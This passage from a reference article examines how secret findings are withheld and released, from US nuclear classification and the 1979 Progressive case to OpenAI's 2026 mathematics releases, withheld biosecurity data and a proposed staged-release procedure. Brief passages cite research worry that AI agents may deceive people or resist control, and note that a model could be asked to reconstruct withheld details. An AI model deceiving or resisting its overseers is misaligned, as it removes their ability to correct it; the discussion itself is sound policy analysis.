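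Outsiders also lost a source of information about the system when the 2018 rule ended the annual report showing how many of Narath's recommendations the department had carried out. The department explained that it had received only one request for the report since 1997. The same rule removed a standing advisory panel on openness, which had in practice disappeared in 2006 when the Secretary abolished its parent board. Congress, however, has kept the recheck. As of July 2026, the U.S. Code still required the Energy Secretary to report accidental releases in every even-numbered year.

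Review has remained slow and uneven since the reforms. When the National Security Archive published its Livermore papers in January 2025, nearly sixty years after the experiment ended, reviewers had blacked out most of one report. The Archive thinks they removed facts that the government had already released in another report, and it has appealed. In undated testimony, the Archive said, "Declassification has collapsed". It is not neutral, because it depends on such releases for its work, but the Livermore papers support its complaint about inconsistency.

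Many people have hoped that computers would clear the backlog. In 1994 Congress set up a programme to develop software that could do the first of the two reviews each document needed, leaving a person to do the second. In 1997 Meserve and colleagues supported the effort but expected to need human reviewers for the foreseeable future. The effort led to the program that the department tested on electronic files in 2000.

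Even with better language software, the rarity of secret pages would remain a problem. Suppose a program never misses a secret page and wrongly flags only one harmless page in a thousand. On the 52 million pages of the 2000 audit, it would have raised about 52,000 false alarms to find 40 secret pages, and people would have had to check every flagged page. On the 150,000 pages reported in November 2005, it would have raised about 150 false alarms and found 115 secret pages. The program would save the most work on files with the fewest secrets, where reviewers could skip nearly everything, but only if they trusted it not to miss a secret page.

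## Who can withhold a finding made by AI, and how such findings are released now

For most of the history of nuclear secrecy, the American government owned the secrets it chose to keep or release. By contrast, a company that runs an AI system with its own money can normally publish what the system finds or keep it as a trade secret without asking anyone. The government can intervene only where a law covers information produced outside the government.

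### Private findings and state secrets

National Security Information rarely covers private work, because officials can classify information under this category only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. If a company uses its own model to find a flaw in a widely used cipher, officials cannot classify the finding as Secret just because disclosure might do great damage. They could classify it if the company had done the work under a defence contract.

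Restricted Data has no such limit, so it doesn't obviously matter whether a physicist or a program produced the data. Suppose a company asks a model for cheaper ways to enrich uranium and one of the answers works. The law, read literally, makes that answer secret as soon as the model writes it, even if nobody at the company has clearance to read it.

The Department of Energy softens this in its regulations. As of July 2026, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but need not give details. The regulations presume that mathematics and other basic science are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified. For new information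 in general, officials consider seven criteria, including how widely it is already known, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and what the public would gain from it. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must not classify it.

The department can now also classify new information in a field that is already open, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature. Its lawyers once thought this was impossible. For example, if a model found a much easier way to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel, the method could become Restricted Data. If the model was private, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to decide.

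A company that suspects it has such a finding cannot check for itself, because the department restricts its classification guides to people who need them. The company may lose the right to publish if it asks the department, but if it publishes before asking, the government may take it to court, as it did a magazine in 1979.

### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He said he worked from public sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy concluded that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. When the editors refused, the government sued.

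On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred publication of Morland's article. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical and Morland's article was technical, and because Congress had expressly allowed injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would restrict free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

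The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. Groves's rule did not account for such combinations, but they would matter constantly with AI systems, which can read and connect far more published material than any journalist. If Warren was right, a model could produce a nuclear secret using only material from public libraries.

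The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The lawsuit had probably helped Hansen, since anyone following the news could infer from it that an amateur had found something the government considered accurate.

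The government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they arise. The only ruling is a trial judge's preliminary order. It is still an important precedent because for half a year it stopped an American magazine from printing an article by someone who had never promised to keep a secret.

### SILEX and other private technologies

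The government has had less trouble when the owner of a technology agreed to secrecy. The American uranium company USEC acquired SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate uranium isotopes, from an Australian company. SILEX was reputedly cheaper than earlier methods and could be used for weapons as well as power stations. The department classified some of its details in 2001. An official told Secrecy News (2001) that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision.

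The SILEX case is weak evidence of what would happen if an owner wanted to publish, because a firm that hopes to sell an enrichment process usually wants to hide the details from competitors anyway. According to Secrecy News, the rule about the Secretary came from public interest groups' objections to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The department responded in 1998 by reserving the decision for its two most senior officials.

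Nobody outside the government knows how often it has used this power. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) corrected an earlier statement on the subject after hearing from two officials, both speaking from memory. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then the department's director of classification, knew of at least one other case, a technology that also used lasers to separate isotopes. Bryan Siebert, who had held the same post, recalled that the department had considered some laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion classified in the early 1970s.

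All three technologies need elaborate equipment, so an owner who hoped to use them had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A company with a dangerous finding that fits in a text file might have less reason to cooperate. If the dispute went to court, judges would have to decide whether a company that publishes a model's output has the same right to free speech as Morland. No American court seems to have decided this for nuclear information.

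### Patents and open research

The government can also restrict inventions through the patent system, even if it had no part in making them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can ask for compensation.

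In 1978 the U.S. patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. It withdrew the order within months, after public protest. The 1980 U.S. House report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* treats invention secrecy, academic cryptography and Restricted Data as three parts of one problem.

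A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Many AI findings would never reach the patent office, because nobody can patent an abstract theorem and American law requires a human inventor. Secrecy orders therefore suit chemical processes and machines better than mathematics, even mathematics about ciphers.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985, instructs agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If an agency must control such results for national security, it should classify them rather than impose a vaguer restriction. The directive covers research that scientists would ordinarily publish, but not work that a company keeps to itself. Acts of Congress override it, including the one on Restricted Data. A university using an AI system on a federal grant can therefore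 rely on the directive for most subjects, but it offers little protection to an AI company studying its own model's output.

### The government's own AI findings

The legal position is simpler when the government runs the AI system. On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models meant to answer questions, test hypotheses and direct experiments. Most of the results will be government information, so officials can apply both systems of secrecy to them.

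The order required the Secretary of Energy to set policies on who owns discoveries made under the mission, including those from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners must follow classification and export-control rules. But the order contains no test like the one Groves wrote for the Smyth Report, so a laboratory deciding whether to publish a finding has to rely on the existing classification rules and whatever policies the department adds.

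In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company could therefore make two similar findings with similar models but fully control only one, because it produced the other for the government.

### OpenAI's mathematics

In 2026 the largest releases of AI findings came from private companies and were in mathematics. In May OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture with an unreleased model, and it later published results on ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The paper presents a proof that it can. OpenAI released the proof as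 a written account and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had solved more than 100 other open problems. It did not name the problems or give a date for publishing the proofs. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, some mathematicians objected that they could not check such a claim.

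An announcement of this kind has drawbacks even when nobody fears misuse. For two weeks, a doctoral student working on a famous problem could not know whether OpenAI had already solved it. Rival companies learned that a current model could solve such problems, but not which ones to try, so the hint was weaker than the one foreign physicists got from Hiroshima.

The title of OpenAI's post refers to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. AGMAI states that its members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they have signed nothing limiting what they can say publicly, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

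AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies do produce significant results this way, the paper says they should release them as soon as possible. For proofs that no human yet understands, it recommends an initial release under certain technical rules, then funding for mathematicians to work out what the proofs mean. Existing non-profit institutions, not the companies, would decide who received the money.

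On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which groups a main result with related arguments or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describe much of what OpenAI released and withheld. The table compares these choices with AGMAI's recommendations.

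| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published short summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems |
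| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Had provided them for about 42 per cent of the main results soon after release |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public record of corrections |
| Write readable papers that cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |

The three-hour average seems to cover only the model's successes among the 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. If each failure also took as long as a success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every family it published. That is about ten times the three-hour average, though still very little for a problem that has been open for decades.

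On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which also gives the 42 per cent figure. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three had no Lean proofs. This is a small piece of evidence that formal checking works. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. A mathematician still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims, and that nobody has proved it before.

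Engadget reported that AGMAI had confirmed the results, while IBTimes Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because AGMAI describes its task as advising on the release, and nine people could hardly have refereed 722 manuscripts in two weeks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people should treat claims that a single AI agent had solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until they could use the model themselves.

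OpenAI may well have safety reasons for not releasing the model, and it says it is working on a responsible release. Those reasons apply less clearly to the prompts. The one line that thezvi quotes is just an instruction to solve the problem even if it is "open". If the rest is similar, the prompts would be of little use to a rival but would help outsiders judge how much guidance the model received.

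A published proof can still be too hard to understand. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once. Smyth had relied on scientists to explain his book to other citizens, but OpenAI's manuscripts are difficult even for specialists. The company plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the main results. Later in October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended that the field build curated repositories and use formal proof to supplement its existing practices (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)).

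No public official needed to approve any of this. Mathematics is not ordinarily Restricted Data, the results did not belong to the government, and OpenAI published the proofs instead of seeking patents on them. Under these laws, the company would have been just as free to publish a manuscript containing a fast way to break common ciphers.

### Who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over unpublished work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been studying a related set of equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted their method, according to Scientific American. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the company's model had solved the related problem independently by quite different means. The public evidence does not settle the matter.

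Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company set its model to work on the prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The work began on 1 September, a week before OpenAI announced its proof, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). After Hiroshima, Soviet physicists knew that a bomb was possible but still needed four years to build one. OpenAI needed only about a week after hearing a rumour, though it spent millions of dollars on computing.

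A similar argument arose in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times.

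Both disputes concern whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries, which Axios called a core question of trust. A company that offers such tools may hold other people's unfinished work alongside its own model's findings. Even if it never misuses that work, outsiders cannot easily verify that. Groves had feared that slighted scientists would talk too much, but researchers who distrust an AI company are more likely to stop sharing information with it, which would make it harder for the company to find out who deserves credit for an idea.

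### Holding back part of a biological result

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025) is a closer parallel to the Smyth Report, because the Microsoft-led team published a finding but deliberately withheld part of it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The team used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins and found that some of the software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers before publishing, and most of them improved their products. The improved software caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

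The paper explains the problem and the repair, but the authors withheld the riskier data and code. They gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and sorted them into tiers by how much harm they could do. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, who employs them and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement not to pass the material on. The arrangement also provides for releasing material to everyone once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

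These rules improve on the Smyth Report because readers know that the authors left something out and whom to ask for it, whereas Groves forbade further questions. The authors also let an outside body decide who gets access, and that body has less of a stake in their reputation or profits. But IBBIS cannot stop another group from repeating the work. Other researchers already had the design tools, and anyone who reads the paper knows that the method once worked against real screening software. The delay was probably most useful before publication, when the software's makers had time to fix it.

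### Models, answers and the time a secret lasts

AI companies have more experience staging the release of models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, and at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built and released a copy of similar size. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

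OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but published the research behind it at the start. A company can delay access to a model and still correct or withdraw it while users depend on the company's computers. A finding is harder to take back, because anyone who has read a short recipe can remember or copy it. Companies can also release findings and models separately. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts without the model, and a company could sell access to a model while keeping its most dangerous discoveries secret.

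In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system whose main product would be findings. They worry that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, could come to deceive people or resist control. They would instead build a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part of the system would propose theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability.

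For example, suppose the data give one theory a probability of 0.7 and a rival theory 0.3. The first predicts that an experiment will succeed with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.2. The system would output 0.69, which is 0.7 × 0.9 plus 0.3 × 0.2. It would weigh both theories rather than choose the one its users preferred, and it would report its uncertainty. Another suggested use is to estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and to block the action if the risk is too high.

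If the design worked, it would reduce the danger of a system acting against its operators, but not the danger of a person using an accurate answer to cause harm. Somebody would have to decide, for example, who could ask how to make a virus spread more easily and who could read the answer. The operator could have the system estimate the harm from publishing an answer, but people would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable. The custodian of a Scientist AI would therefore face much the same choices as Groves, and far more often if the system answered thousands of questions a day.

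How long a custodian could keep such an answer secret depends partly on how soon other people have systems that can find it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download and run an open model, often after removing the developer's safeguards, while people can use a closed model only through the company that owns it. By that estimate, if a closed model could make a finding in January, anyone with enough computing power might be able to make it by May.

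Four months is a third of the one-year limit Groves set in 1945, but it is only an average across general tests of ability. A finding could stay secret longer if it depended on private data, a laboratory experiment or millions of dollars of computing. The same is true if it came from an unreleased model, since the closed models in such comparisons are mostly ones the public can already use. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, so developers of open models may need more than four months to match it. But another company with an equally strong private model might need only a few days, as OpenAI did in September after hearing that Anthropic had solved a prize problem.

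## How a staged release of AI findings could be planned

Unless the finding concerns nuclear weapons, a company that discovers something dangerous with its own model usually has to make its own rules for releasing it. It has no equivalent of the orders Groves sent Smyth in May 1945, and it may have only a few months before someone else's model finds the same thing. The nuclear record contains most of the parts of a workable procedure. The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis of those parts, and no agency or company has adopted it as a whole.

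In an invented example, an AI system finds a serious flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals and banks use to store their files. Anyone who knew how to exploit the flaw could read those files. The company that owns the AI system is the custodian of the finding, and the program's makers do not yet know about the flaw.

### Recording and dividing the finding

The custodian begins by writing a complete record of the flaw, the code that exploits it, the prompts, the model version, the model's failed attempts, and any unpublished work by others that contributed to the result. Like Smyth's complete draft, this record gives people something definite to apply the rules to, and the custodian has to keep it from nearly all of its own staff.

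The custodian can still prove later that it had the record on a certain date by registering a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might trade data and ideas, proposes registering hashes of a system's prompts and experimental plans to establish where an idea came from. In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, registered hashes could have shown what each side had and when, but not whether one side had heard about the other's work.

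The custodian then divides the finding into four parts. The atomic bomb project can be divided in the same way.

| Part | Invented example | Atomic bomb project | Public knowledge after August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The program has a serious flaw | A bomb is possible | Complete, from the bombing itself |
| Principle | The kind of programming mistake behind it | Fission and the chain reaction | Most of it |
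| Method | The steps that reach the flaw | The processes for separating uranium | An outline |
| Working details | Code that carries out the attack | The critical equipment | Very little |

Marking the sensitive parts of a document at the start takes much less work than looking for them later. The Department of Energy had generally classified a whole document at the level of its most sensitive passage, and its 1997 reviewers wanted authors to mark each portion separately instead.

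### Deciding what to withhold

For each part, the custodian should estimate how long secrecy could keep it from attackers and from defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which each side would have obtained the knowledge without publication. If criminals would probably find a flaw in a program within a year but the program's makers never would, secrecy mainly hurts the makers.

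A custodian of an AI finding can test in days how easily others could discover the part it withholds, by giving the problem to other models and counting how often they find that part. Groves could only imagine what fifteen scientists might discover in a year, and the Livermore laboratory needed almost three years to test what a few physicists could do. If a freely available model finds the withheld part in an afternoon, secrecy protects very little. If the models fail, the result is weaker evidence, because an attacker may be more patient or have a better model next month. The custodian should run the test on its own computers, since putting the question to a rival's service would give the rival a hint.

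The custodian next applies written criteria. It should withhold a part only if it can say who could misuse that part, what harm they could do, and how much sooner publication would let them do it. The criteria should allow a large public benefit to outweigh a small risk, which Groves's 1945 rule did not, and should exclude embarrassment as a reason to withhold. The National Research Council wanted anyone who classified a document to identify the paragraph of the classification guide that required it, and a custodian could similarly note the criterion behind each cut.

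Companies also keep secrets to make money, which is legal and normal, but they should not present this secrecy as a safety measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a single four-level ladder of disclosure for both dangerous material and trade secrets. One ladder is simple to use, but a reader cannot tell from a restricted level alone whether publication would endanger the public or reduce the company's revenue. The custodian should therefore state the reason for each restriction.

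Groves's rule tested items one at a time. The Department of Energy's reviewers warned that someone also has to check the assembled document, because its parts may be more sensitive together than separately. Four parts can form only eleven combinations of two or more, so a custodian can check them all. A good way is to give the planned release to a trusted expert who has not seen the full record and ask them to work out the missing part. The custodian can also repeat its test on other models, once with the planned release and once without it. The difference between the two results gives a rough measure of how much the release would help an attacker.

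People outside the company should then review the decision. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a review board for RAND, an American research organisation, that includes outside experts, but managers choose when to call the board and make the final decision. Microsoft's arrangement for its protein research is stronger because IBBIS, the outside non-profit, decides who sees the withheld data. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this work permanently, so IBBIS does not have to ask it for money every year.

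Outside review can also make a release too cautious. At a workshop on publishing computational biology, Diggans said that authors tend to remove information until every reviewer is satisfied, which gives the most risk-averse reviewer outsized influence (National Academies). A custodian can limit this by asking reviewers to argue from the written criteria and then vote, instead of giving each a veto.

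### Fixing the next stage

Officials who classify ordinary national security information must try to set a date or event for its release, but Restricted Data has no such limit. The National Research Council wanted every newly classified document to carry a schedule for review. A custodian of AI findings should also set a review schedule for each part it withholds.

An event is usually a better trigger for release than a date, because release should depend on whether people have protection. Microsoft's team, for example, waited until companies had widely adopted the improved screening software. But the event may never happen, or nobody may be responsible for noticing it, as with the Tolman Committee's most sensitive subjects. A custodian can avoid this by also setting a date for outsiders to review the restriction, whether or not the event has happened.

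The custodian should name contributors at the first stage, including those whose work is still secret, to avoid the resentment that the Manhattan Project's chemists felt. A note that someone's contribution will appear later would reveal almost nothing about it.

After publication, the custodian should never remove anything silently. The sentence Groves had removed became easier to notice once readers could compare two editions. A public notice of the cut would be more honest, but it would point to the same passage. If the custodian has published something dangerous by mistake, it will usually do better to leave the text alone and speed up work on the safeguard. It should keep a public record of any corrections it makes for other reasons.

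### Choosing the month

Suppose the custodian must decide when to publish the method. The following calculation uses arbitrary units. Publication brings the public a benefit of *b* a month, for instance because engineers learn to avoid the same mistake. Misuse costs *h* a month until a safeguard exists in month *d*, and *k* a month afterwards. Other people will find the method in month *r* anyway, after which the custodian's choice makes no difference. If the safeguard comes before the rediscovery, publishing in month *t*, no later than *r*, gains:

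*b*(*r* − *t*) − *h* · max(0, *d* − *t*) − *k*(*r* − max(*d*, *t*))

The first term is the benefit from publication until others find the method. The second is the cost of misuse before the safeguard, which is zero if the custodian waits for it. The third is the cost of misuse between the safeguard and the rediscovery, or between publication and the rediscovery if publication comes later than the safeguard. With *b* = 4, *h* = 10, *k* = 1, *d* = 6 and *r* = 18, the results are:

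| Month of publication | Benefit | Misuse before safeguard | Misuse after safeguard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 6 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best time to publish is month 6, when the safeguard is ready. Before then, each month of waiting gives up 4 units of benefit and prevents 10 of harm, a net gain of 6. Afterwards, each month still gives up 4 but prevents only 1, a net loss of 3. Publishing immediately is no better than keeping the method secret until others find it. Month 6 remains the best time whenever the monthly benefit lies between the two rates of harm, *h* before the safeguard is ready and *k* after. If the benefit were greater than *h*, the custodian should publish at once, and if it were less than *k*, the custodian should not publish before others do.

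The best month to publish is the same whenever others would find the method, as long as they would find it after the safeguard is ready. Publishing in month 6 gains 18 if they would find it in month 12 and 54 if they would find it in month 24. People have been bad at predicting rediscovery. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. But a custodian who made an error of that size would often still choose the right month.

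An error about when the safeguard will be ready matters more. If the custodian has promised to publish in month 6 but the program's makers do not finish their repair until month 9, publishing on the promised date gains only 9, while waiting for the repair gains 27. This is another reason to tie publication to an event rather than a date.

The calculation changes if others will find the method before the safeguard is ready. Suppose they find it in month 4, roughly the lag Epoch AI estimated for open models. Publishing immediately would then lose 24, so a short delay still helps. But from month 4 to month 6, attackers could use the method against unprotected users. The custodian should put most of its effort into an earlier repair, since each month cut from that period prevents 9 units of harm.

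*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more detailed model to study a related choice about when a company should release an AI system that can find and repair software flaws. An attacker only needs to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out, and wait for users to install it. If both sides get the system on the same day, the attacker still has the advantage of fewer steps, and if neither gets it, the defender gains nothing, so the company does best by giving it to defenders first.

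They calculate that defenders should get a head start of about 24 weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. With that head start, their measure of how often attackers strike falls from 0.34 to 0.27. The ranking of the three options is more believable than the 24-week figure, because the inputs include estimates from five simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, and the best head start falls to 12 weeks if the contest involves one flaw instead of two.

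Landolt and colleagues also show a weakness of the simple formula, which treats the safeguard as complete in month *d*. An attacker can compare a program before and after a repair to see what changed, so the repair partly discloses the flaw. Landolt and colleagues use an average of about 63 days for software companies to deal with a known flaw. In the invented example, the custodian should therefore count the safeguard as ready when most hospitals and banks have installed the repair, which may be months after the makers send it out.

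### When a summary gives away the rest

A summary that describes the finding in general terms may seem safe to publish immediately. If its benefit is 4 a month and the harm from misuse is 1 a month, with or without a safeguard, publishing it now yields a net benefit of 54 over 18 months, and waiting reduces that.

The result changes if the summary helps somebody work out a part that the custodian has withheld. Suppose the finding also includes a dangerous recipe that does a net 50 units of harm a month once attackers know it. If the summary leads them to it more than about 1.1 months sooner, the extra harm exceeds the 54 units gained, and publishing the summary was a mistake. Even a 10 per cent chance of bringing the recipe forward by a year adds 60 units of expected harm, which is also more than the gain. A 1 per cent chance adds 6 units.

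The custodian therefore has to distinguish between small probabilities, which is difficult. Atanda and colleagues score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and look up the result on a grid. They admit that such grids work badly for rare events, because chances of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent may get the same score even though the second is a hundred times the first. They recommend calculating the expected harm of rare events more directly.

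AI is likely to make summaries more revealing. Software companies and researchers publish short notices of flaws so that users will install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will let attackers turn these notices into working attacks much faster. It also points out that one flaw often implies similar ones elsewhere in the system, so a notice may help attackers find flaws that nobody has fixed.

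This is a problem for proposals that treat a finding's existence as the safest part to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a delayed-release level in its ladder, at which researchers would immediately announce that they are withholding something and explain why, then release the material later. Such an announcement is good for accountability and usually harmless if it is vague. But knowing that a finding exists can be a strong hint, as it was after Hiroshima and in the race for the mathematics prize problems. In the invented example, the custodian could register a hash and announce that it holds an unpublished finding about software security, without naming the program.

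### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* also looked to nuclear secrecy for lessons and rejected simply restricting publication because openness has many benefits. A stronger objection is that the bomb was unusually easy to keep from people because nobody could build one from secrets alone, whereas someone with code that exploits a flaw needs only a computer. If the code gets out, the harm can begin that day, so officials would not get the years to respond that they had while other countries built bomb plants.

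The bomb also had one main custodian in 1945. Several companies now have AI models of similar ability, and each can publish without asking the others. Suppose five companies have the same finding and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing it in any month. The chance that all five stay silent for six months is only about 21 per cent. A careful company therefore has to account for the chance that a rival will publish when it estimates the rediscovery time. The four governments that restricted centrifuge research in 1960 dealt with a similar problem by agreement, but there were only four of them and they were allies.

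If a company publishes a summary of an AI finding and also sells access to the model that made it, a customer can paste the summary into the model and ask for the rest. Withholding details then protects them only if the model refuses to answer. This problem did not arise with the Smyth Report, because readers could not question Smyth's draft about the passages Tolman's team cut.

One good reply to these objections is that laboratory skill and supplies still limit what people can do in some fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that physical resources and experiments will hold back AI science more than a shortage of ideas will, since many plausible ideas fail when tested. A text describing a new material or chemical process may therefore be of little use without a laboratory. This reply is weaker in biology, because the same paper warns that desktop machines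 for making DNA could let people avoid the checks at commercial suppliers. It suggests building controls into the machines. The reply does not help at all with software, where the text may be all an attacker needs.

A company can stage access to the model as well as to the finding. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts biological questions into three sets. A model would answer ordinary questions for everyone, answer questions with notable potential for misuse only for verified researchers, and refuse the most dangerous ones except for biosecurity specialists who need the answers and pass further vetting. By April 2026, leading developers were increasingly restricting who could use their most capable systems at all, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). A custodian should plan the two releases together. Before opening the model to the public, the custodian should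 be ready for people to have the withheld parts of the finding.

Staged access works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, and only until an open model catches up. Restricting what models learn could delay that. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026) proposes narrow restrictions on biological data, with regular reassessment by governments so that the restrictions do not outlast their purpose.

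The nuclear comparison is most useful for findings that still require a laboratory or a factory. For software, the custodian can borrow the methods of dividing and reviewing a finding, but should expect secrecy to last months rather than decades.

### Proposals for publication rules

Most current journal rules on AI concern honesty about how authors used it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) reports that many journals now ask authors to declare where and how AI helped them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) proposes adding a graded statement of AI use to each manuscript, and a similar statement for reviewers. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so those who do cannot admit it. These statements would help record how the work was done and assign credit, but they would not stop dangerous findings from being published, since an author could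 fully declare the use of AI in a paper that contained instructions for causing harm.

The developers of The AI Scientist, a program that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers on it, set a stricter rule. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) explains that they decided in advance to withdraw all the program's submissions after peer review, even successful ones, because scientists had not yet agreed on norms for such work. They set the rule beforehand so that the decision did not depend on the results. But they also released papers in a public repository, so the rule prevented formal publication without keeping the text from the public.

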